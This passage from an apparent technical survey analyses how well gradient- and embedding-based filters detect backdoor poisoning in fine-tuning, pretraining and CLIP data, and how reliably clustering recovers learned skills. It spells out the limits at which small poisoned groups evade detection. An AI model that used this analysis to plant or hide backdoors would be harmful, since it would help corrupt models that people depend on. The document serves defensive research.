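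The reference model helped by shrinking the pool. It flagged essentially all the poison and about 15% of the clean examples, which by the earlier rule multiplies the signal ratio by 2.6. After this filter, clustering flagged no clean examples, even with groups of 100. It caught 99% of the poison in two of the attacks and 65% in the third, where it may have missed one of the three groups. On datasets with no poison, RFTC still removed 0.04% to 9.4% of the examples.

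### Scoring each example by itself

*GradSentry*, by contrast, compares no pairs. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, compute the output-layer gradient for one example at a time and measure how evenly its strength is spread over different directions. They take the 16 largest singular values of the gradient matrix, which measure its strength along 16 perpendicular directions, and divide each by their sum to get fractions p₁ to p₁₆. The score is the normalised entropy

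H = −Σ p_j log p_j / log 16.

H is 0 if one direction has all the strength, 0.25 if two directions share it equally, and 1 if all 16 do. Poisoned examples tend to have a higher H than clean ones. GradSentry plots the distribution of H across the dataset and places the cutoff in the valley between the two peaks, or at 0.7 if there is no clear valley.

Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry with Llama-2-7B and datasets of the same sizes as in the GraCeFul tests, again with 10% poison, and added a fourth attack that rewrites the prompt in the style of the Bible. GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all 16 tests. In each test it also flagged one to four clean examples on two of the datasets, about 25 on the third, and 250 to 300 of the 3,061 on WebQA.

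GradSentry also caught every poisoned example at every poisoned share tested, from 1% to 90%. At 1%, there were 34 poisoned examples among 3,401 or 50 among 5,000, so m/√n was only 0.6 or 0.7. On data with no poison, GradSentry flagged 11% of WebQA and less than 1% of each of the other datasets. GraCeFul flagged 48% of the clean WebQA data because it always splits the examples into two groups, even when none are poisoned.

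The √n limit doesn't apply to a per-example score, because the score doesn't add up similarities to all the other examples. Its noise doesn't depend on n, so one poisoned example is as easy to catch as 500. The number of false alarms still grows with n. If the clean scores follow a bell curve, a typical poisoned example outranks all of them only if it lies more than √(2 log n) standard deviations above their average. This threshold is 4.3 standard deviations for 10,000 examples, 5.3 for a million and 6.1 for 155 million.

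In return, each poisoned example must look unusual by itself, and the members of the running example do not. An auditor who doesn't know their shared direction could score each vector by its squared distance from the background mean. Members score 50σ² higher on average, but background scores have a standard deviation of about 71σ², so members stand out by only 0.7 standard deviations. Flagging the top 1% of a million examples would catch about 13 of the 250 members along with about 10,000 others. Similarity to each other distinguishes these members, and a per-example score does not measure it.

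Zhao and colleagues suggest that a poisoned example scores high because its gradient must both preserve the model's normal behaviour and teach the link between trigger and reply. Reply length may be a simpler explanation. The output-layer gradient is a sum of rank-one matrices, one per predicted token, so it can't have more nonzero singular values than there are predicted tokens. A score of 0.7 requires at least seven. If the loss covers only the reply, a clean five-token answer can't reach that score, but the added phrase about the link makes every poisoned reply long enough to reach it. All four attacks used this phrase, so the experiments can't separate the two explanations.

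The score also depends on the choice of layer. When Zhao and colleagues computed it from early or middle layers instead, it often flagged every example in the dataset.

An attacker who knew how a filter worked could try to make poisoned examples look more ordinary. Zhao and colleagues tested one such attack and still caught every poisoned example, but the poisoned replies kept the same ending. They did not test an attacker who optimises examples directly against the filter's score, and they limit their claim of robustness accordingly.

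### Comparing each example with a small random sample

The smallest poisoned share that any of these filters detected was 0.01%, in the training data for a model of images and text. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a method for training two networks to match images with their captions. They poisoned as few as 230 of about 2.3 million image–caption pairs by adding a small patch to the image and changing the caption to mention a banana. This was enough for the backdoor to work every time. Here m/√n is 0.15, lower than the 0.25 of the running example at a million.

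Huang and colleagues trained the model on the poisoned data, then compared each image's vector with those in a random batch of 1,024. A poisoned image's batch has about a 90% chance of containing no other poisoned image. In that case, its nearest neighbours are ordinary images, and they are far away because the network has learned to represent the patch strongly. Each image's score compares the distance to its 16th nearest neighbour with the same distance for each of its 16 nearest neighbours. An image in a much emptier region than its neighbours gets a high score.

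A lack of other cluster members weakens an eigenvector, but it helps this method because it leaves each poisoned image isolated. The method needs only about a thousand comparisons per image but, like GradSentry, requires every poisoned image to be unusual on its own.

The AUC for the 230 poisoned pairs was 0.9986, so on average about 3,200 clean pairs ranked above a poisoned one. Removing the top-ranked 1% of the data disabled this backdoor. The scores were less reliable when a transformer replaced the convolutional image network, with AUCs from 0.71 to 0.99 across ten attacks. The same search also found a cluster that nobody had planted, in which one caption about birthday-cake candles appeared 798 times with similar images. The researchers recovered a pattern for this caption from the model, and it worked as a backdoor on 92% of test images.

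### Spectral signatures on models of code

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* applied spectral signatures to models that summarise Python functions. Each poisoned example paired an altered function with a fixed summary that described the function as loading safely from disk. The researchers poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the data, varied how many eigenvectors they used to score the examples, and removed the highest-scoring 10% or 15%.

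At 1% poison, the backdoor still worked 98% of the time on average after filtering with one to three eigenvectors and retraining. Filtering with ten or more cut its success rate to 11%. This fits the theory, since a smaller cluster's eigenvector ranks lower. At 5% and 10% poison, the filter did poorly on average with either range, leaving success rates of 76% to 92%.

These averages come from two older models, CodeBERT and CodeT5. On the newer 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, at a 1% poisoning rate, raising the number of eigenvectors from 10 to 50 cut the success rate from 25% to 12.5% for one type of trigger and from 100% to 50% for another, but left it at 100% for a third. The published figures imply that the filter removed at least nine in ten of the poisoned examples in every case. The backdoor for the third trigger survived even though only about one in 1,200 of the remaining examples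 was poisoned.

The percentage of poison caught can therefore be misleading. Across the settings on the two older models, its rank correlation with the filter's success at disabling the backdoor was only 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that was clean. Neither figure gives the number of poisoned examples left, which may matter most in a large dataset. A filter that catches 96% of 10,000 poisoned documents leaves 400, more than the 250 that were enough in the pretraining experiments.

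The paper doesn't give the number of training examples. At a 1% share, m/√n is √n/100, which is above 1 for any dataset of more than 10,000 examples.

### Ranking by known unsafe replies

When an auditor knows what bad behaviour to look for, gradient search can handle much larger datasets. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) ranked 939,343 fine-tuning examples by how closely their gradients matched those of known unsafe replies. They simplified the LoRIF compression method by dropping the curvature correction and using only the last four blocks of the network. Each weight matrix then contributed 64 numbers per example, and processing the whole dataset took about an hour on eight H100 processors.

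They first tested the ranking on models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code. They used gradients from the models' harmful replies, none of which were about programming, to try to separate the 6,000 insecure examples from 6,000 similar secure ones. The AUC was 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model. If the scores are normally distributed, the insecure examples scored on average about 1.6 standard deviations higher than the secure ones for Mistral and 0.4 higher for Qwen.

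Such a signal would be weak in a search for a rare cluster. If 250 targets in a million examples scored on average 1.6 standard deviations above the rest, the top 1% of the ranking would contain about 55 of them and 10,000 other examples. Keeping only that 1% would still be a useful first filter, since it would roughly double the signal ratio.

Reddy and colleagues then removed the 20% of the large dataset that best matched unsafe replies, about 188,000 examples. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated jailbreak attack and kept most of their abilities. But this dataset had no planted cluster, and nobody knows which of its examples weaken safety, so the experiment gives no detection or false-alarm rate.

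### How the tests compare with 250 documents

The table sets the main tests beside the 250-document case. The false-alarm range for GradSentry comes from its tests on clean data.

| Test | n | m | m/√n | Poison caught | Clean examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of insecure code | 12,000 | 6,000 | 55 | AUC 0.60 and 0.87 | – |
| GraCeFul, three question-answering datasets | 5,000 | 500 | 7.1 | 98–100% | 0% |
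| GraCeFul, WebQA | 3,401 | 340 | 5.8 | 87–89% | 0% |
| GraCeFul, translation, one group | 10,000 | 500 | 5 | 98–99% | 4% |
| GraCeFul, translation, three groups | 10,000 | 200 per group | 2 | 34–100% | 2–4% |
| RFTC | 10,000 | 100 per group | 1 | 65–99% | 0% |
| GradSentry | 3,401–5,000 | 34–50 | 0.6–0.7 | 100% | 0.06–11% |
| Random batches, images and captions | 2.3 million | 230 | 0.15 | AUC 0.9986 | – |
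| 250 documents, running example | 1 million | 250 | 0.25 | untested | – |
| 250 documents, largest poisoned model | 155 million | 250 | 0.02 | untested | – |

For language models, the lowest poisoned share at which any of these filters worked is 1%, about 6,000 times the share that the 250 poisoned documents made up in the largest poisoned model's training data. Clustering gradients worked well at 5% and 10% but gave mixed results with groups of 2%.

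Several of the studies varied m with n fixed, including those of RFTC, GradSentry and the code models. None of the studies held m fixed while increasing n, which would test the √n limit most directly. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of examples, but apparently kept the poisoned share at 10%, so m grew along with n. Researchers could run the more direct test with fairly little effort by adding more and more clean examples to the same 250 poisoned ones and recording when each method stops finding the poisoned examples. If they also measured ρ and s, they could compare the result with the formula.

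### From fine-tuning to pretraining

All the language-model filters described here ran on fine-tuning data. Zhao and colleagues say that GradSentry needs further study before anyone applies it to pretraining. Computing time may not be the main obstacle to filtering pretraining data. At the speed Reddy and colleagues report, 155 million examples would take about 1,300 processor-hours, although pretraining documents may be longer and take more time.

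False alarms are a bigger problem. Even at its lowest false-alarm rate, 0.06%, GradSentry would flag about 93,000 clean documents among 155 million. The rate would probably be higher on web text than on tidy question-answer pairs, because web text includes broken pages, tables and lists of random codes. If the entropy score does depend on the number of tokens, it would also be less useful for web pages, since almost any page is long enough to have 16 sizeable singular values.

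The poison may also differ. In the fine-tuning tests, the poisoned replies in each group share a fixed phrase, which gives them similar error signals. The 250 pretraining documents each contained a different string of random tokens, so their error signals may have little in common, and ρ could be much lower. But several hundred random tokens are unusual by themselves, so a simple per-example score such as the loss might find these documents more easily than clustering would. A backdoor that teaches fluent text would not stand out in this way.

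An auditor can also examine the model instead of the data. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, fine-tuned models on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones that inserted biased content into replies on one task. Their method finds the tasks on which the fine-tuned model's predictions differ most from the original model's, then looks for phrases that recur only in the fine-tuned model's replies. It detects stronger attacks more reliably. It doesn't require finding the poisoned examples, but it does require the original model for comparison, and after a pretraining attack there may be no clean earlier version.

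## Finding narrow skills when nobody knows the right answer

Someone who plants 500 poisoned examples in the training data can count how many of them a search returns. Nobody can do this for the skills that a language model picks up from ordinary text, because no complete list of those skills exists. A researcher can read a cluster and judge whether its members belong together, but this only catches false discoveries and can't reveal skills that the search missed.

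### Four hundred groups from 10,000 predictions

The Pythia experiment in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* was designed to test a theory of why models improve so steadily as they grow. In this theory, a model's abilities consist of separate skills, or quanta. The model has either learned a skill or not, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. If the kth most common skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1), the loss remaining after a model learns the first k skills falls in proportion to k^−α. Each skill suddenly improves the predictions that depend on it, but the average over thousands of these jumps looks smooth.

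Across the Pythia models, the loss fell with model size with an exponent of about 0.083. If the number of skills a model can hold grows in proportion to its parameters, skill frequencies should fall as k^−1.083. To check this, the researchers needed to find the skills and count how many predictions used each one. Their method, Quanta Discovery from Gradients, has four steps:

1. Choose 10,000 tokens that the 19-million-parameter model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, which means it gave the right token a probability above 90%.
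2. Compute the gradient for each, leaving out the input embeddings, the output layer and the normalisation layers.
3. Convert the cosine similarity c of each pair to an angular similarity, 1 − arccos(c)/π, which runs from 0 to 1.
4. Run spectral clustering on the result and ask for 400 clusters.

The conversion in the third step hardly affects what the search can find. When c is small, the angular similarity is about 0.5 + c/π, so ρ and s shrink by the same factor.

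The researchers also excluded tokens that the model could have predicted by copying a three-token sequence from earlier in the text. Such tokens are common, and the method had trouble grouping them in early tests. This means it did poorly on at least one skill that the researchers already knew about.

The clusters average 25 members. In the planted-cluster model with n = 10,000, an eigenvector can be used to detect a group of that size only if ρ/s exceeds √10,000/25 = 4. For a group of ten, the ratio must exceed 10. In some graphs with more than √n communities, other algorithms can detect groups below this limit, but this search did not use them. The search returns 400 groups even if far fewer are detectable, so the number of clusters is not evidence of the number of skills.

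### What the slope can tell

The researchers plotted cluster size against size rank for many choices of the number of clusters. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the outer edge of all these curves had a slope of −1.24, compared with the predicted −1.08. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two slopes are compatible.

The same method gave the wrong slope in a test where the researchers knew the right one. They trained a small network on 500 artificial subtasks, each of which was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies fell as k^−1.4, but clustering 10,000 of the network's gradients gave a slope of about −1.1. This error of 0.3 is almost twice the gap between the measured and predicted slopes for language. If the method flattened the language curve by as much, the true slope would be about −1.5.

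They also built a toy model of the clustering process, with 1,000 groups of artificial vectors. In the main version, the kth largest group had 1,000/k members. The toy curves looked most like the real ones when the vectors had 1,000 dimensions and the noise was twice as large as the spread of the group means. With those settings, two members of a group have an average cosine similarity of 0.2 and s is about 0.032, so ρ/s is about 6.3. There are about 7,000 vectors, so a group needs more than 13 members to pass the eigenvector limit. Only about 70 of the 1,000 groups are that large, so the toy model can produce a curve like the network's even when an eigenvector could reveal only 7% of the groups. A close-pair search might have done better, because with 7,000 examples it needs ρ/s above about 6, however small the group.

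The frequencies predicted by the theory raise a further doubt. If skill use falls with rank k as k^−1.083, the most common skill accounts for about 8% of predictions. The hundredth would then supply about five of the 10,000 examples, and the thousandth less than one. If the model had learned only 1,000 skills, these numbers would rise to about 12 and one. The researchers therefore measured the slope over ranks where a skill should have at most a dozen examples. An eigenvector can reveal a group of 12 only if ρ/s is above 8.

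The theory has had mixed success elsewhere. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a formula for how loss depends on model size and the amount of distinct data. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory can accurately predict how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists rival explanations of the smooth improvement, including some based on the overall statistics of the data instead of separate skills. So even a precise match between the slopes would not prove that the clusters were skills.

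### Clusters that share an answer

Most of the 400 clusters consisted of predictions of a single token. The researchers read them and judged that the predictions in a cluster usually also shared a reason. But, as with the loss kernel, predictions of the same token could cluster together even if the reasons for them differed.

The error signal that enters the network at its output depends on the model's vectors for the right token and the alternatives. Suppose that all token vectors are equally long and perpendicular to each other. If two predictions have the same right token but different alternatives, their error signals have a cosine similarity between 0.5 and 1. The similarity is near 1 if each prediction spreads the remaining probability over many alternatives, and 0.5 if each puts all of it on one. If the two predictions have no tokens in common, the similarity is 0. Real token vectors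 are not perpendicular, but predictions of the same token should still have unusually similar error signals. Leaving out the output layer's gradient doesn't prevent this, because the same error signal passes back into the layers below.

A small group can therefore easily reach a ρ/s of 4 if its members share an answer. Most clusters that a reader finds coherent may be of this kind, while skills with varied answers go undetected. Some skills with varied answers did appear, including counting upward. When the researchers repeated the search on a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, one cluster seemed to involve predicting a noun that the story had already mentioned. Another contained the word "time" after "Once upon a", which a simple text search would also have found.

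One possible check is to compare only predictions with different answers, much as Adam and colleagues did with ImageNet labels. If a group still appears, its members must have something in common other than their answer.

### How many skills a sample can reveal

Unlike a fixed set of poisoned documents, a natural skill keeps its share of the data as the sample grows. If a skill accounts for a fraction p of predictions, a sample of n contains about np examples of it. The eigenvector limit, m > (s/ρ)√n, then becomes

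p > (s/ρ)/√n.

A larger sample therefore reveals rarer skills. With the frequencies that the theory predicts, p = k^−1.083/12.6, where 12.6 is the sum of k^−1.083 over all ranks. Solving for k gives the number of skills common enough to pass:

| Examples searched | Skills above the limit if ρ = s | If ρ = 4s |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6 | 24 |
| 1,000,000 | 56 | 200 |
| 100,000,000 | 470 | 1,700 |

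The returns diminish quickly. A hundred times as much data reveals only about eight times as many skills, because the count grows as n^0.46.

For the Pythia experiment, the calculation gives 24 skills at ρ = 4s, and these cover about 27% of the 10,000 examples. The other 73% use skills that are each too rare to pass the limit, but k-means still assigns those examples to clusters. The estimate doesn't depend much on the details, rising to 35 with the measured slope of −1.24 and to 49 if the model had learned only 1,000 skills. In reality ρ varies from skill to skill, so a search would find some rare skills with very similar gradients and miss some common ones with varied gradients. The cluster sizes would therefore be a poor guide to the frequencies of all skills.

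### Patterns in 780,000 tokens

Gordon and colleagues searched a much larger sample, with 60,000 tokens from each of 13 kinds of text, including computer code, legal documents and maths problems. They used a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. For each token they recorded a list of 32 susceptibilities, one for each of 32 parts of the model. The susceptibility of a component C, such as an attention head, is

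χ = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ − L],

where ℓ is the loss on the token, L is the average loss over the data, and φ_C is the rise in average loss when only C's weights change. As with the loss kernel, the covariance comes from many small changes to the trained weights that keep the loss low. Two tokens get similar lists if their losses respond alike to changes in each component.

Their local search, based on random walks and conductance, returned 510 clusters, which average 976 members each and cover about 64% of the tokens. A similarity matrix built from lists of 32 numbers has at most 32 nonzero eigenvalues, so the 510 clusters couldn't each have had their own eigenvector. One cluster contained 60 tokens, mostly dashes between phrases. An eigenvector would reveal 60 examples among 780,000 only if ρ/s were above 14.7, but with 32 numbers per token the ratio can't exceed about 5.7. The local method can find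 such a group because the group only has to be denser than its surroundings.

Many clusters reflected a token's function as well as its identity. Asterisks used for multiplication were in different clusters from asterisks that mark italics, and most opening quotation marks were separate from closing ones. One cluster contained the letters h, u, y, o and w as variables after a multiplication sign. Still, the average entropy of the tokens in a cluster was 1.23, about the same as for two or three equally common tokens. Shared answers therefore explain much of the grouping here too.

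Gordon and colleagues had an AI model label each cluster and checked the labels by hand. For 12 clusters, they also checked 30 random members against the label. More than 90% of these members fitted in seven of the clusters, and fewer than 75% fitted in only one. They chose some of the 12 clusters at random, but others because they were good illustrations or had unusually varied tokens.

Gordon and colleagues then compared the clusters with the features of sparse autoencoders, which learn from activations and so provide a partly independent check. A feature counted as a match if it was unusually active on at least 80% of the sampled members. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match. They caution against reading too much into this figure, since a token can activate several features but belongs to only one cluster. The autoencoders also came from a larger Pythia model, with 70 million parameters.

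This comparison could expose missed skills, because a feature with no matching cluster may represent a skill that the clustering missed. But the comparison only started from clusters and looked for matching features, so it did not check for unmatched features. The autoencoders for the three layers used have about 98,000 features in total, so the 259 matches account for at most 0.3% of them. Many of the other features may be duplicates or meaningless, but some probably correspond to patterns that the clustering did not find.

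The results on larger models are better evidence that the search misses clusters. Gordon and colleagues recomputed the susceptibilities with five models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that the original 510 clusters still held together, with conductance well below that of random sets. But when they reran the search on each larger model, it returned only 241 to 358 clusters, most of them already known. A larger model has presumably not lost half the patterns that a tiny one learned, so some of the 510 must have merged with others or been missed by the search. Gordon and colleagues suggest that noisier distances and a wider range of responses in larger models may blur the clusters.

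The results also depended heavily on the method used to change the weights. With plain random noise, which doesn't favour changes that keep the loss low, the search found 288 clusters covering about 21% of the tokens. Opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate groups.

### Carrying in addition

Arithmetic is a middle ground between planted clusters and natural text, because the model learns its own way to solve the problems but the researchers know which steps each answer requires. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* describes a 9-million-parameter model that learned to add two three-digit numbers. The researchers used the 5,000 output digits from 1,250 sums to test whether clustering would separate the digits that require carrying a 1 from those that don't.

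An initial clustering of the digits by how the loss on each one changed during training largely separated them by position but did not find carrying. In the best cluster, 51% of the digits involved a carry. This was hardly better than chance, because 45% of tens digits and 49.5% of hundreds digits receive a carry if the digits of the two numbers are random.

Their own method, POLCA, splits each loss curve into several. Between two moments in training, the weights change by Δθ. If g is the gradient of the loss on one digit and b is a direction of length 1 in the space of weights, the part of the loss change that comes from movement along b is about

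(b·g)(b·Δθ),

plus a small correction for curvature. Adding up these changes over time gives a separate learning curve for each direction. The researchers used up to 50 perpendicular directions in which the overall loss curved sharply at some point in training. They then clustered the curves for each direction separately.

The best carrying cluster was now 97% pure and contained 74% of the carry digits that the algorithm had not set aside as outliers. Random directions still gave a cluster that was 90% carries, so the exact directions seem to matter less than the splitting.

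This is the clearest case in which researchers could tell that one method had missed a skill and another had found it. They could tell because they already knew about carrying, and they used that knowledge to pick the best cluster from all the directions. Someone without labels would have had to notice that cluster among the others.

The experiment provides little evidence about small skills. With random digits, about 1,180 of the 5,000 output digits are tens or hundreds digits that receive a carry, so m/√n is about 17. The poor result with ordinary loss curves therefore came from the similarity measure, not a shortage of examples. The clustering algorithm also ignored any group with fewer than 150 members, or 3% of the sample, so it could not have found a rarer skill.

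For English text, the researchers trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and clustered 12,600 tokens, with a minimum cluster size of 300. They counted a cluster as interpretable if a simple pattern of parts of speech, such as a word after a punctuation mark, described most of its members. Of the 26 directions they examined, 22 had at least one such cluster. One cluster contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and another contained similar phrases that don't, such as items in a list. A skill based on meaning would fail this test even if a cluster captured it perfectly. The researchers say the discarded directions probably contain other skills.

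### Judging clusters by what they do

Some researchers test whether a cluster is useful instead of reading its members. Wu and colleagues first used gradient clusters to recover which of two AI models had written a maths solution, with an F1 score of 98.7%. They then clustered a large collection of maths solutions with no known groups, trained models to reproduce each cluster's style separately, and divided the attempts at each test problem evenly among the styles. The models solved up to 10% more problems than after ordinary training.

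Such a gain doesn't require the clusters to be real skills. If two models solve a problem with probabilities p₁ and p₂ per attempt, dividing t attempts evenly between them succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p₁)^(t/2) · (1 − p₂)^(t/2).

Splitting t attempts evenly between the two models is more likely to solve a problem than picking a model at random for each attempt, whenever their success rates p₁ and p₂ differ. For example, if one model succeeds half the time and the other never does, two attempts from each succeed 75% of the time, compared with 68% for four random choices. Two models trained on arbitrary halves of the data will also differ on some problems, so they can produce this gain too. On a number puzzle with two known search strategies, Wu and colleagues found that splitting the training data at random sometimes helped, though it did not beat splitting by strategy. If the clustering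 missed a strategy, the gain would only be smaller, and nobody would know how large it should have been.

*Gradient Atoms* describes a more direct test. The data were 5,000 instructions and replies used to fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter model. Each of the method's 500 components, or atoms, is a direction in the space of weights, so one can shift the model's weights along it and see how the replies change. Shifting them along the atom for bulleted lists raised the share of replies with bullets from 33% to 94%, and shifting them the opposite way reduced it to zero. For computer code, the share rose from 42% to 58% one way and fell to 28% the other.

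All five atoms tested could reduce their behaviour, but only these two increased it by more than 12 percentage points. The increases are stronger evidence than the reductions because a large enough push damages the model, and a damaged model might stop producing lists or yes-or-no answers for reasons unrelated to the atom.

These results also show a problem with ranking clusters by how similar their members are. An atom's coherence is the average cosine similarity among the 20 documents that use it most. The paper describes most of the atoms that scored below 0.1 as noise or overly broad mixtures. The atom for bulleted lists scored 0.103 but had by far the strongest effect, while the atom for yes-or-no answers scored 0.647 and raised its behaviour by only 12 points. An atom that perfectly captured the cluster in the running example, with ρ = 0.02, would score about 0.03, so nobody would be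 likely to test it.

The paper acknowledges that 5,000 documents may not cover rare behaviours. If a behaviour appears in one document in 1,000, the sample contains about five examples, fewer than the 20 that the coherence score uses.

### Examples that use several skills

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* borrows terms from genetics, calling a prediction monogenic if it depends on one skill and polygenic if it depends on several. The researchers tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but the loss on most improved at several sizes, which suggests that those predictions are polygenic. The researchers acknowledge that learning might instead be gradual and not involve separate skills.

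The signal weakens when examples use more than one skill. If an example's vector is an equal mixture of q perpendicular skill directions, its component along each direction shrinks by a factor of √q, so the excess similarity between two such examples that share one skill falls from ρ to ρ/q. In the running example at n = 10,000, the signal ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.25 if each of the 250 members used two equally strong skills, and to 0.83 if each used three. With three skills, an eigenvector could no longer reveal the group, even though all 250 examples still used the shared skill.

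Putting each example in exactly one cluster can also split a skill's examples across several clusters, as in the earlier case of poisoned documents spread over ten topics. A reader might find one of these clusters coherent and have no reason to suspect that it contains only some of the skill's examples.

Gordon and colleagues' theory of their clusters also implies overlap. They describe each token's list of susceptibilities as a weighted sum of the model's responses to many patterns in the data. Tokens form a simple cluster when they share one dominant pattern that the model responds to strongly. Tokens with a more even mixture may fall between clusters, which may be one reason 36% of the sample belongs to none. Gordon and colleagues suggest that finding more structure in larger models may require dictionary learning, the approach behind Gradient Atoms.

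POLCA and Gradient Atoms both allow clusters to overlap. POLCA can place a token in a different cluster for each direction, but it keeps the directions perpendicular, so one direction may still mix several skills. In Gradient Atoms, the typical atom is active in about 100 of the 5,000 documents, or roughly ten atoms per document. When the penalty on the coefficients was a tenth of the chosen value, a typical atom was active in half the documents and blended unrelated patterns. At ten times the chosen value, no atom was active in any document.

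Allowing overlap can also split one skill into several pieces. Among the 50 most coherent atoms, three were for correcting grammar and five for writing code, perhaps because they covered different programming languages or levels of difficulty. An auditor who removed only the documents behind one of the code atoms would probably leave much of the skill in the data.

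## Checking a found cluster and interpreting an empty result

A clustering program returns groups even when the data contain no real clusters, so an auditor who finds a promising group first has to rule out chance. That requires a null model, which describes what the search would return if there were no cluster.

### Comparing eigenvalues with noise

For a table of independent noise, the Tracy–Widom law describes how the largest eigenvalue μ varies by chance. The rescaled value

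n^(2/3) · (μ/(s√n) − 2)

exceeds 0.98 in only 5% of large noise tables. In the running example at n = 10,000, this puts the cutoff at 4.004, barely above the noise edge of 4. The cluster's eigenvalue of 5.8 passes easily.

Bickel and Sarkar (2013), in *Hypothesis Testing for Automated Community Detection in Networks*, based a test for graphs on this law. Their null hypothesis is that every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link. The law fits small or sparse graphs poorly, so they corrected the test using 50 graphs simulated under the null hypothesis.

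But passing this test only shows that the data have some structure, and text always does. A few hundred French documents would be enough to pass it. Geneticists have the same problem when they test whether a sample of people contains distinct populations. Patterson, Price and Reich (2006), in *Population Structure and Eigenanalysis*, introduced a Tracy–Widom test for this, and allowed for correlated genetic markers by estimating an effective number of independent ones. Limpiti, Intarapanich and colleagues (2011), in *Study of large and highly stratified population datasets*, later drew samples of 10 to 200 people from a simulated population with no subgroups, and the Tracy–Widom distribution fitted well only for samples of 70. When they split real data from 3,945 people until the test detected no more structure, they got 109 populations, compared with 49 under their own stopping rule.

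Parallel analysis builds the null from the data instead. The auditor scrambles the data, usually by shuffling each coordinate's values among the examples, then recomputes the eigenvalues and keeps only the original ones that exceed those from the scrambled data. Hong, Sheng and Dobriban (2020), in *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips*, show that shuffling fails when some examples are noisier than others, because it averages out the differences in noise. In one simulation with a single real component, the shuffling method selected eleven.

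Their alternative reverses the sign of each entry with probability one half. This keeps the size of every entry but scrambles any pattern shared across many of them. If the noise entries are independent and symmetric around zero, and the auditor requires the top eigenvalue to exceed those of all T scrambled versions, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1/(T + 1), or 5% with 19 versions.

*Network Signflip Parallel Analysis for Selecting the Embedding Dimension* (Hong and Cape, 2025) extends the method to symmetric network matrices. When K contains similarities computed from vectors, flipping the signs of the vectors' entries and then recomputing K gives the right cutoff if the coordinates are independent. Flipping the signs of K's entries directly would give the wrong cutoff, because the similarities aren't independent. In the running example, with the diagonal set to zero, this second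 method gives a cutoff of about 4, but noise eigenvalues reach about 8.

Real coordinates are correlated. Flipping their signs separately destroys these correlations, which makes ordinary background directions look like discoveries. Hong and colleagues saw this in simulations and fixed it by flipping correlated blocks together, which requires knowing the blocks. Flipping each example's whole vector would preserve every correlation between coordinates, but it would leave the eigenvalues of K unchanged, so there would be nothing to compare them with. A very strong background component can also survive the flipping, raise the cutoff and hide weaker components.

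*Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) uses another null, a single bell-shaped cloud with the same covariance as the data. That covariance already includes the cluster's contribution, so a large top eigenvalue isn't evidence of a cluster. The test instead measures how tightly the examples bunch into two groups. In the running example, about 240 examples would lie more than three standard deviations out on one side of the leading eigenvector, compared with 13 in a bell curve. A small group of French documents would also bunch, so a significant result doesn't show that the cluster is behavioural.

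The auditor could instead model the known background groups and test for one more, but the available theorems allow only limited backgrounds. *Multiple Hypothesis Testing To Estimate The Number Of Communities* (2025) assumes groups of similar size and, for dense graphs, requires their number to grow more slowly than n^(1/4), which is only 10 at n = 10,000. The best null for an audit may be a comparable dataset that the attacker could not have altered, such as an earlier crawl of the same websites.

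### A group chosen for its similarity will look similar

*Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) shows that if an auditor uses an ordinary test to check whether the members of a found group are more alike than other examples, the test will produce far too many false positives. This happens because the clustering algorithm already forms groups so that they differ.

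If the running example had no cluster, only noise in 2,500 dimensions, the 250 examples with the highest scores on the leading eigenvector would still have an average excess similarity of about 0.005. An ordinary test that treated their 31,125 pairs as a random sample would put that average about 43 standard errors above zero.

Testing the group on fresh data doesn't solve the problem, because cutting a single bell curve in the middle gives two halves whose averages are 1.6 standard deviations apart, and the same cut gives the same difference in new data. Gao and colleagues instead calculate how large a difference to expect given that the algorithm chose those clusters. Their original method covers hierarchical clustering and requires a model of the noise.

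### Stability

A real group should reappear when the auditor changes details that shouldn't matter. *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery* (2025) describes a check for individual clusters. The researcher splits the data in two and clusters each part separately, then trains a classifier on the first part's cluster labels and uses it to label the second part. If a cluster is real, the points the classifier assigns to it in the second part should match a cluster found by clustering that part directly.

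Small clusters can fail this check because halving the data lowers the signal ratio. In the running example at n = 40,000, the ratio would fall from 1.25 to 0.88, and the cluster would not be found in either half. Samples that keep 90% of the data lower the ratio only to 1.19, but they overlap so much that an accidental pattern may also reappear. *Clustering Stability* (2010) warns that changing the data too little makes any result look stable.

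The auditor should also repeat the search with different random seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in their seed. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features, only 30% were shared across seeds. The rest are not necessarily noise, because Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that unstable features reflect the same low-dimensional structure from run to run, but each run divides it up differently. Comparing the examples each run picks out is therefore better than matching features one by one. Two unrelated lists of 250 from 10,000 examples would share about six examples, so an overlap of 150 could hardly be chance.

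Retraining the language model itself with another seed is a stricter test. If the group reappears, it probably reflects something in the documents. If it doesn't, the group may still have mattered to the first model, since the most influential examples can differ between models.

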